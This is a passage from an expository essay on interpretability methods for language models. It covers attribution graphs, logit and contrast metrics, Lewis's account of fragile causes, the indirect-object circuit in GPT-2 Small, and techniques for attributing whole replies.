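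If the effect is which capital the model names, "Texas" looks like a more proportional cause than "Dallas", since a question about Houston should also lead to "Austin". If the effect is instead the exact logit of "Austin", the shortcut matters too, because Dallas and Houston probably contribute different amounts by routes that bypass "Texas". If they do, the proportional cause would have to distinguish between the two cities.

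Lindsey and colleagues say attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are the successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call these cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in one context but not how widely.

Ameisen and colleagues have direct evidence that generalising from one prompt to others is difficult. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each "say during" feature was active on only some. Larger transcoders had more specialised features, so how specific the causes in a graph are depends partly on the size of the transcoder. Someone who had studied one of the twelve prompts could have correctly identified a cause of "during" there and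 wrongly expected it in all the others.

### What a single logit measures

The edges into the "Austin" node explain its logit, but a logit means little on its own, since only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. If we add a constant $c$ to every logit, it cancels out of the softmax formula:

$$\frac{e^{z_v + c}}{\sum_w e^{z_w + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_v}}{e^c \sum_w e^{z_w}} = p(v)$$

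Suppose a model has only three possible tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A component that added 3 to each logit would change them to 8, 6 and 4 but leave the probabilities, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. Yet it would supply 3 of the 8 units in the first token's logit, so an explanation of that logit would have to include it as a major cause. The pruning algorithm weights the output nodes by probability, but this would not remove the component, because the component feeds all of them.

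Subtracting the average of all the logits from each one before tracing back fixes this. Both sets of logits then become 2, 0 and −2, and the idle component drops out. The open-source library's code does this subtraction. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that traces and describes circuits automatically, instead starts from the plain sum of the five highest logits, so the effect of a component that raised every logit equally would be counted five times.

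A logit minus the average is really a comparison. It equals the average of the differences between that token's logit and every logit in the vocabulary, so it measures how far the model favours "Austin" over a typical token. That is still not the same as how likely the model is to say "Austin", as the three-token model shows:

| Logits | First logit minus the average | Probability of the first token |
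|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 8, 6, 4 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 5, 3, −5 | 4 | 0.88 |

In the third row, the second token has become more likely, and the probability falls although the centred logit stays at 2. In the last row, the centred logit doubles because the third token has become much less likely, but that token was already very unlikely. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens with negligible probability on a given prompt. A component could raise the centred logit of "Austin" considerably just by lowering the logits of those tokens.

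Even after centring, tracing one token's logit does not separate features that promote several similar tokens from features that favour that token over the others. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a 65 per cent probability. The words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote basketball, football and other sports. The name activates features that promote basketball and suppress football. Both groups help explain why the logit of "basketball" is high, but only the second does much to explain why the model preferred basketball to football. To separate them, a researcher has to choose a rival token and trace the difference between the two logits, which the open-source library also allows.

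### Fragile events

The philosopher David Lewis considered what happens when we describe an effect too finely. In the simplest case of his analysis, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Firing squads are a problem for this view. When eight soldiers shoot a man, he would still have died if any one of them had not fired, so no single shot seems to be a cause of his death. One way out is to describe the death in such detail that a death from seven bullets would have been a different event. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, calls an event fragile if even a small change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event.

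If the death is fragile enough, each bullet is a cause of it, but so are many other things. Lewis imagines a gentle soldier in the squad who does not shoot. A ninth bullet would have made the death slightly different, so the soldier helped to cause it by not shooting. In another example, a man named Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly alters the death, so the dinner is a cause too. Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, adds that a distant planet's gravity makes a minute difference to how a thrown rock shatters a bottle.

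The exact value of a logit is a fragile effect of this kind. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, any component that writes even slightly along the direction for "Austin" changes the logit of "Austin". An unpruned graph with millions of edges therefore contains what Lewis calls a "flood of spurious causes", including the equivalents of the distant planet.

An attribution graph has an advantage over a list of causes because its edges have sizes. Lewis's later account also relies on size. He asks how much the time and manner of the shattering would have changed, and no longer tries to decide whether a slightly different shattering would have been the same event. He argues that we can then neglect the planet, just as we can call a box empty when it contains a little dust. Pruning applies the same idea to a graph. Philosophers still disagree about how serious a problem these extra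 causes are. Williamson (2020), in *Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality*, finds Lewis's criticisms of extreme fragility unpersuasive, and Zolotarev (2026), in *A Critical Reply to Williamson's "Fragility, Influence, and Intrinsicality"*, defends them.

### Deciding which causes are negligible

Someone still has to decide how small a contribution must be before we can neglect it. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, which asks for the acronym of an invented security group, at four thresholds. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph:

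| Share of influence kept | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

They set the thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. This is a sensible way to design a diagram, but it means the number of causes in the graph depends on how much a person can take in as well as on what happened in the model.

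Lewis thought that the context determines what we may neglect. Suppose the poisoner is glad that Boddie is dead but horrified that he died slowly, and says that this wouldn't have happened if Boddie hadn't eaten dinner. Lewis grants that the dinner might then count as a cause. The poisoner is, in effect, no longer explaining the death but the slow death. Similarly, if we want to explain why "Austin" is the most likely token, we can neglect any change that leaves it the most likely, but we can neglect very little if we want to explain its logit to two decimal places.

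A fixed share of influence does not correspond to either of these effects. Suppose the two highest logits are 5.00 and 4.99. Removing a contribution of 0.02 from the first would put the second token on top, although that contribution is only 0.4 per cent of the logit. If the second logit were 1, removing a contribution of 2 from the first would leave the order unchanged. How much a contribution matters depends on the gap between the two logits, which the pruning rule does not include.

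Pruning by size also keeps anything that contributes a lot to several likely tokens, such as the features that promote every sport. The researchers later remove some of these by judgement. Ameisen and colleagues say that their simplified diagrams often leave out parts that are "boring" but necessary, such as features that register "this is a math problem" when the model adds two numbers. These features are boring if the question is why the model answered 36 + 59 with 95 and not 98, but they would be a large part of explaining why it replied with a number at all. Pruning therefore excludes the distant planet, but the researcher still chooses the grain, partly by setting the threshold and partly by deciding what is interesting.

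The default choice of output nodes also affects what a graph explains. The algorithm weights these nodes by probability, so a graph for the Michael Jordan prompt explains a blend of the most likely tokens, not just "basketball". It therefore gives credit even to features that affect only the less likely sports.

### Grouping the nodes automatically

The Dallas diagram needed supernodes because a pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes. How to group the nodes depends on the question too. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. They merged the three because only the word's initial D matters for the acronym. They call this grouping somewhat subjective, and in 2025 no automatic method they tried could produce all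 the groups they needed.

Two projects from 2026 automate this step. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model descriptions of the features and ask it to group them. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. This suggests that the pattern in the Dallas graph is common for questions of that form, although finding a group does not show that the group has the predicted effect. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of completions of Wikipedia text and used a language model to pick out the ones worth a person's attention.

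Arora and colleagues group ordinary MLP neurons by what they do. For each neuron, they calculate how much of its activation comes from each token of the prompt and how much it adds to each of the most likely next tokens. They then cluster neurons that are similar in both respects across many prompts. Language models describe the clusters and test how well the descriptions predict the neurons' behaviour. The clustering resembles grouping internal states by their effects, as proportionality requires. It also depends on which effect is chosen, so the clusters may change if we trace different output tokens. The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand, and this number works much like a tolerance because more clusters preserve finer distinctions.

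They ran the system on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with 64 clusters. On the Dallas question, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Most clusters made little difference to the most likely answers when set to zero, but two had large effects. Without a cluster that the system labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas", with 93.4 per cent probability. Without the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Both clusters support "Austin", the first mainly over the name of the state and the second over the capital of a neighbouring state.

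## Explaining why one name is chosen over another

The obvious next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting this word indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". John is the only other person in the sentence, so researchers usually ask why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", and they usually measure this preference as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

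Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used this score to find a circuit in GPT-2 Small. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. This figure is probably lower because "Mary" counts as accurate only when it is more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, and the model sometimes gives a higher probability to a word such as "the". Ranking "Mary" above "John" and answering "Mary" are therefore different behaviours to explain, and the model does the first far more reliably.

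### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. For each head, they took the activation from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, which gives no clue to the answer, and substituted it only along the direct route from that head to the logits. If the logit difference changed a lot, the head mattered. They then looked for the heads that fed into those heads, and so on.

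The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. In the apple sentence, its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Induction heads do the same job by a less direct route, with help from previous token heads.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pass this information on, which reduces the attention that later heads give to John.
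3. Name mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to the name that is left and raise its logit.

There is some separate evidence for each step. The name movers give the right name 59 per cent of their attention on average. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among a name mover's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads moved the name movers' attention back towards the first "John".

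Wang and colleagues also tested what the duplicate token and induction heads contribute. Patching in their output from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in their output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position lowered it less than 8 per cent as much. The effect of these heads therefore depends on where the repeated name first appeared, and hardly at all on which name it was. This makes "the name in second place came up again" a more proportional cause than "John came up again", just as "red" explained Sophie's peck better than "scarlet".

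Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) and head 11.10 attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Patching either one increased the logit difference, so both normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. They belong in an explanation of how strongly the model prefers Mary, but matter less to an explanation of only which name it prefers, because Mary would usually win by more without them.

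When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit. Just as different neurons could have carried the same pain in Yablo's wincing patient, different heads could have copied the same name. "Some head copied the name that was not a repeat" may therefore explain the preference for Mary better than an explanation that cites heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

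With everything outside the circuit disabled, the logit difference was 87 per cent of the full model's. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, but matched it less well when the researchers disabled the same heads in both. The 26-head circuit also failed the hardest version of this test, which searched for sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ most. They differed by as much as 3.09. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* shows, for this circuit and two others, that scores like the 87 per cent figure are highly sensitive to how the ablation is set up.

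The best evidence for the general account may be sentences that Wang and colleagues designed to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then repeating Mary should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 Small then ranked John above Mary 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence was about John. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

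### What a contrast leaves out

In their ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced each disabled activation with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This average keeps whatever those sentences have in common, including the information that a name should come next. The score of 87 per cent therefore measures how well the circuit selects the right name when the rest of the model still provides that information.

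An explanation of why a model chooses one name over another can leave out large effects, as an invented example shows. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Mary", "John" and "the". Component A adds 2 to the logit of each name, component B adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" only, and the logit of "the" stays at 0.

| | Logit of "Mary" | "Mary" minus "John" | Probability of "Mary" | Probability of either name |
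|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Without A | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Without B | 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

Removing A leaves the logit difference at 1 but makes the model noticeably less likely to name anyone. Removing B reduces the difference to 0 but hardly affects whether a name appears. So A explains why the next word is a name, and B explains which name it is. The logit of "Mary" combines both effects and makes A look twice as important as B. The probability of "Mary" also combines them, but makes B look more important.

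In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) argue for the logit difference by imagining a head that, like A, raises the logits of all names. They say that this head is important but should not count as part of the circuit for this task. That is right if the circuit is supposed to explain why the model chooses between Mary and John as it does, but leaving out A would be a serious omission if the circuit is supposed to explain how the model completes the sentence.

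As with "I" and "Sure", the logit difference depends only on the ratio between the two names' probabilities. This coarsens an effect differently from merging "Sorry" with "I can't", but the earlier result still holds. Two internal states that give every token the same probability also give the same logit difference, so a contrast can merge classes of internal states but cannot split them. Here it merges all the states that differ only in the contribution of A.

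Comparing "Mary" with a different word would merge different states. If we ask why the model prefers "Mary" to "the", the difference is 3 with both components, 1 without A and 2 without B, so A is now the larger cause.

### Probability and KL divergence as rivals

Zhang and Nanda compared scores on real models, starting with factual recall. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Kevin Meng and colleagues had earlier suggested that the model retrieves such facts in its MLPs at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject, then restored the original MLP outputs at each token position separately, five neighbouring layers at a time. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

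| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With a similar subject swapped in, probability makes the last token look more than four times as important as the middle ones, while the logit difference makes them look nearly equal. With random noise, the two scores give opposite answers about which tokens matter more. The interventions were identical in each row, so these differences come entirely from the score. This is probably because a probability near zero barely changes until the logit has risen a lot, so probability gives disproportionate weight to the largest interventions.

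Measuring by probability can also miss negative heads, which work against the right answer. For the names task, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that "John" became the correct completion, and restored one head at a time from the original run. "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, and since a probability can't go below zero, no head could lower it by more than that. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a negative head meant lowering the probability by at least 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so it was missed. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005, and measuring by probability missed both negative heads. The logit difference can keep falling below zero, so using it revealed both heads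 in both experiments.

The alternative prompt, like the score, affects which name movers are found. Changing only the second "John" revealed at most one of the three, while changing the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three with almost every technique Zhang and Nanda tried. They suggest that changing the second "John" traces information about which name is repeated, whereas the other change shows where the model processes the names themselves.

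Another option is to take the model's whole output as the effect. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution from the intact model and $Q$ is the distribution after an intervention. The divergence is zero only if every token keeps the same probability. In the invented example, it is 0.132 without A and 0.115 without B, so both count as causes, with effects of about the same size. KL divergence shows that the next-token distribution has changed, but it does not distinguish a change in whether a name appears from a change in which name appears.

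Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable score for finding circuits, and they detected both negative heads with it in their main experiments. It also avoids both problems we found with the logit of a single token, since it ignores equal changes to every logit and gives almost no weight to a component that only pushes down tokens that were already very unlikely. But it defines the behaviour to be explained very finely, so anything that alters the balance between "the" and "him" counts as a cause, even if the researcher only wanted to know about Mary and John.

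### Contrasts as explanations for people

Contrast can also help identify which words in a prompt lead a model to choose one continuation over another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applies this idea, which it takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton. GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually attribute this mostly to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". The attribution shifts to "dog" when the question is why the model chose "barking" over "crying", and to "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

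One of their methods gives the $i$-th input token the score

$$S^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big) \cdot x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for that token, $q$ is the model's output for a candidate next token, $y_t$ is the token it chose and $y_f$ is the alternative, which they call the foil. The gradient measures how much a small change in $x_i$ would alter the gap between the two candidates. The ordinary version of the method leaves out the second term.

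Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical point, where the relevant evidence is known. In "Many teenagers were helping", for instance, "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong. The contrastive methods generally picked out the relevant word better than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. Their advantage tended to grow with the distance between the evidence and the word to be predicted.

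The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students in machine learning had to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 per cent with an ordinary one and 65.6 per cent with a contrastive one produced by the formula above. On the half of the examples where GPT-2 had got the word wrong, students given contrastive explanations were right 52.3 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

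Another experiment by Yin and Neubig is more directly relevant to how to group outputs. They computed explanations for each of a set of common target words against 10,000 foils, then clustered foils with similar explanations. When the target was "he", female pronouns formed a cluster. When it was "man", the cluster included "fruit", "ship", "glass" and other mostly inanimate nouns.

These clusters can be interpreted in terms of causes. If two foils get exactly the same scores from the formula against the same target, subtracting one explanation from the other cancels the target and leaves a score of zero for every input token. By this method, then, nothing in the prompt favours either foil over the other. This is close to the earlier test for merging outputs, which is whether a cause ever changes the difference between their logits. Here the grouping comes from the model's behaviour, although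 the researcher still chooses the target, the sentences and the number of clusters.

### Contrasts for real failures

"Mary" and "John" are a convenient pair because they are the only candidates in the sentence. When a model makes a mistake in ordinary use, someone has to work out which token was wrong and what it should have been. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on failures by small models in the open Qwen3 family. The failures came from four benchmarks, which test instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and long tasks with software tools (GAIA2).

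The researchers looked for the earliest token that led the model away from a correct answer. Four other language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The contrast token had to bring the model back to a correct answer when it replaced the mistaken token. The researchers took the highest-ranked suitable token from the model's own ten most likely, or from a larger model's top ten if none of those worked. If that also failed, they tried to work out a token by hand. They also required the mistaken token's logit to be more than 1 above the contrast token's.

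Such a pair existed for only 40.7 per cent of the failures in mathematics, 20.8 per cent in instruction following, 19.6 per cent in programming and 17.0 per cent in the tool-based tasks. For instruction following and the tool-based tasks, the main obstacle was that about two thirds of all failures had no contrast token. A single token often cannot rescue a reply if the model lacks the ability to continue correctly, or if the error built up over several steps. In these cases, the question "why this token and not that one?" may have no good answer because no suitable alternative exists.

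The method was often informative when a clean pair existed. One user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have followed the instruction. According to the scores, the instruction about commas gave " and" no support in this model but clearly supported it in the larger Qwen3-4B. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

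Tan and colleagues looked more closely at 57 clean cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2 and could not explain 23 of them from the input words alone. They explained some of these by building an attribution graph between whole activation vectors, which is coarser than the feature graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Mathematics remained the hardest, and many failures there were still unexplained. One model correctly wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4, but then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The model did not obviously neglect anything in the prompt, and the researchers suspect that they would have to trace the calculation through individual neurons.

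Whether a pattern of scores explains a failure is also partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators agreed on only half of the mathematics cases before they discussed their criteria, and on 88 per cent of a set of programming cases afterwards.

The interventions give firmer evidence. In each of 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring input tokens, fewer than two on average, was enough to change the model's first choice from the mistake to another token. This shows only that those tokens helped the mistaken token win, not that the model would have chosen the contrast token instead, because many words could replace a mistaken comma.

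For each of 12 failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast tokens. On average, 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same. This is reassuring for a rough diagnosis, although a quarter of the leading causes changed with the contrast token.

### One task, several circuits

So far "the circuit" has meant the one Wang and colleagues found by averaging over many sentences. These included both "When Mary and John went" and "When John and Mary went", with Mary as the answer in each case. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a separate circuit for each prompt to see whether averaging hides differences between prompts.

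The researchers wrote 3,000 prompts that combined the two name orders with 15 wordings. For every prompt that a model got right, they started from the components that directly affected the answer and worked backwards. At each attention head, they looked for what made it attend to one token more than others, which an attribution graph with frozen attention leaves out. They split each earlier component's output into separate directions and removed these contributions, the most influential first, until the head's attention to the token fell below a threshold. The contributions they had to remove, which they call signals, became the edges of the circuit. They then clustered the prompts' circuits by the share of signals each pair had in common.

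The circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups that depended on the wording. The larger Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

In GPT-2 Small, the name mover 9.9 copies the right name whichever order the names come in, but the signals that direct its attention depend on the order. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' automatic system labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong person, so the circuit relies on more general cues about repetition and parallel structure. A language model wrote the labels, and 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed the researchers' statistical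 test for having an interpretable label. The exact wording of any one label should therefore be read with some caution, but the difference in the signals does not depend on the labels.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) study how far the circuit for this task generalises. They point out that a model might handle a new prompt format by reusing the same components, using them differently or using other components altogether. GPT-2 Small uses head 9.9 for both name orders, but the head responds to different signals in each.

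How different two circuits look depends on how finely researchers describe them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found that circuits made of sparse autoencoder features agreed closely with the known heads in GPT-2 Small, but differed subtly between the two name orders. The later prompt-by-prompt study repeated its clustering with circuits described by their components, by the connections between those components, and by the signals those connections carry. The groups became easier to separate as the description became finer. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for a multilingual model. The languages mostly shared the same heads, but some signals were specific to one language.

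However, separate clusters do not always mean importantly different mechanisms. In Pythia, the researchers compared typical circuits for "were working at the" and "were commuting to the", and found them very similar. One of the few differences was that a head also acted on the final "to" in the commuting sentence. They suggest this is because the model may need to tell apart the two instances of "to" in that sentence.

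Whether GPT-2 Small has one circuit for this task or two therefore depends on what we want to explain. If we want to explain why the model prefers the right name across all these sentences, the two sets of signals produce the same result in different ways, and a proportional explanation can merge them into one process in which the model detects which name is repeated and copies the other. Explaining the preference in one particular sentence also requires the order of the names, because a "second item" signal helps Kelly in one order and would help the wrong person in the other. We expect blocking that signal to do the most damage where the right name comes second, and an average over both orders would show a moderate effect that might not be accurate for either. "The circuit for indirect object identification" is thus an incomplete description unless it also specifies the model, the range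 of prompts, the score, and whether the parts are heads or the signals that pass between them.

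## Explaining a whole reply

The circuit for indirect object identification explains the choice of a single word, but someone who asks why a model refused to write a threatening letter wants an explanation of a whole reply. Researchers have three main ways to represent a whole reply so that they can look for its causes. They score one stored reply, average the model's activations over a turn of the conversation, or generate many replies and count how often they fall into a given class.

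### One reply and a class of replies

The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum of log-probabilities. The probability of a class of replies, such as refusals, is the sum over all the replies in it:

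$$P(\text{class} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in \text{class}} P(y \mid x)$$

The probability of one exact refusal can be far lower than the probability that the model refuses at all. If a refusal has 100 tokens and each had a probability of 0.8, the whole refusal had a probability of $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. The model may still refuse nine times in ten, because there are so many ways to word a refusal. If no refusal were more likely than this one, it would take more than 4 billion different refusals to make up the 90 per cent.

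A model's refusal rate and the log-probability it gives to one particular refusal can also have different causes. Suppose a refusal has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, so its log-probability is about −22.3. One intervention cuts the refusal rate from 90 to 10 per cent without changing which refusals the model prefers. Every refusal becomes a ninth as likely, so the log-probability of this one falls by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Another intervention only makes the model prefer "cannot" to "can't", which lowers the probability of one token in the refusal from 0.8 to 0.08. The log-probability falls by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, but the refusal rate stays the same. Measured by the log-probability of this refusal, the change of wording therefore has a slightly larger effect than the 80-point drop in the refusal rate.

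### Scoring a stored reply

The score of a stored reply is still a reasonable thing to explain if the question is about that particular text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces that score back to the words of the prompt to find which ones supported the model's reply and which opposed it. One example is a passage that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, with a question about "the author of the play".

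They run the model on the same reply twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked. The quantity to explain is the difference in score:

$$\Delta F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_{\text{original}}, y_{<t}) - \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x_{\text{masked}}, y_{<t})$$

DeltaTrace then divides $\Delta F$ among the masked tokens, using the slope of the straight line between the two runs to trace the output back through the network. The usual method uses slopes at a single point, which can be inaccurate when the change is large.

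This helps with attention because a head multiplies a weight by a value, and both can change. Suppose masking changes the weight from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value from 2 to 1, so their product falls from 1.2 to 0.2. Slopes taken at the original run would predict a fall of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Using the averages of the two runs gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.0, the actual fall. Repeating this kind of step back through every layer gives each prompt token a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to $\Delta F$. Although the total is measured, the shares depend partly on a convention. In this example, 0.4 of the change occurs only because the weight and the value changed together, and Liang and colleagues chose to split it equally between them.

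DeltaTrace was tested on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The main test masks the highest-ranked prompt tokens in 20 steps and records how quickly the score of the stored reply falls. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on ten tasks. It did worse than FlashTrace, an earlier method, on the three tasks that ask the model to look up several keys in a text, but better on the three that ask for several values of a single key. On questions that require combining facts, DeltaTrace ranked all the supporting sentences highly in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for FlashTrace.

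The masking test measures the same score that the method explains, so good results do not show what the model would have written without the masked words. The runs with and without masking both keep the earlier tokens of the reply fixed, so the test misses any cause that works by changing those tokens.

Suppose the question asks when the author was born, and the model first names a person and then gives a year. With the clue "the author of the play", it names Shakespeare with probability 0.9 and Walton with probability 0.1. Masking the clue reverses these probabilities. With or without the clue, the model then writes "1564" with probability 0.95 after "Shakespeare" and 0.05 after "Walton". If the stored reply already contains "Shakespeare", masking the clue leaves the probability of "1564" at 0.95, so the clue seems to have no effect on the year. If the model writes its own reply, masking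 the clue lowers that probability from 0.86 to 0.14. Scoring the full stored reply would show the clue's effect on the name, but still not on the year.

Walker and Ewetz (2025) address part of this problem in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their graph has a node for each token of the prompt and the reply, so the clue can get credit for the year through "Shakespeare". They multiply the influences along each path, as in the pruning of attribution graphs. To keep these products stable, they set negative influences to zero, which removes the distinction between support and opposition that DeltaTrace preserves. The graph also describes only the reply the model gave, not the one about Walton.

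Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, defend this restriction to one text. They delete one step of a model's written reasoning at a time and measure how the log-probability of each later step changes. This method explains the specific steps a user sees, and it takes much less computation than generating new text. They divide each step's score by the step's length, because a sum would give longer steps larger scores.

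An explanation can also start from one reply and let all its tokens change. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise that could have produced the observed reply, then intervenes on the model and generates a new reply with the same noise. Any differences between the two replies therefore come from the intervention rather than from a new random draw. In these comparisons, common interventions had considerable unwanted side effects on the text.

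### Averaging over a turn

A reply can have a property that no single token has, such as being wrong or repetitive. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, look for such properties by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn, which is one message from the user or the model:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

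They then train a sparse autoencoder on these averages instead of on single activations. They reason that details about individual words vary from token to token and mostly cancel out, while the topic or style persists through the turn.

The researchers used another open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and a large collection of real conversations. One reply wrongly claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. For this reply, the turn-averaged autoencoder had an active feature for "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". An ordinary autoencoder had features for digits and arithmetic, but the researchers found none for the error.

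Averaging features over a turn captures what kind of reply it was but loses details that distinguish it from similar replies. In one test, a language model judged which list of features described a turn more completely, and the turn-averaged features won 88 per cent of their comparisons. In another, the model had to match a list to the right text among ten. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with the strongest ordinary ones.

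They also make attribution graphs much smaller. A ten-turn conversation with 250 tokens gives about 5,000 possible nodes over four layers, compared with about 128,000 when every token has its own nodes. Der and colleagues built such a graph for a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Pruning left about 1,300 nodes, from which they selected a path by hand. It led from features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns, through one for jailbreaks (prompts meant to override a model's safety rules), to one for repetitive text. The corresponding path through ordinary features led back to "JSON" and the names of chemical compounds.

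This explanation is much more readable, but it is a single, hand-picked case. The evidence that the edges are causal covers 300 conversations. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each conversation, the researchers added the earlier feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the later feature. The edges almost always predicted correctly whether the later feature would increase or decrease. They predicted the relative size of the change less well than edges between ordinary features did, and their accuracy fell as conversations became longer.

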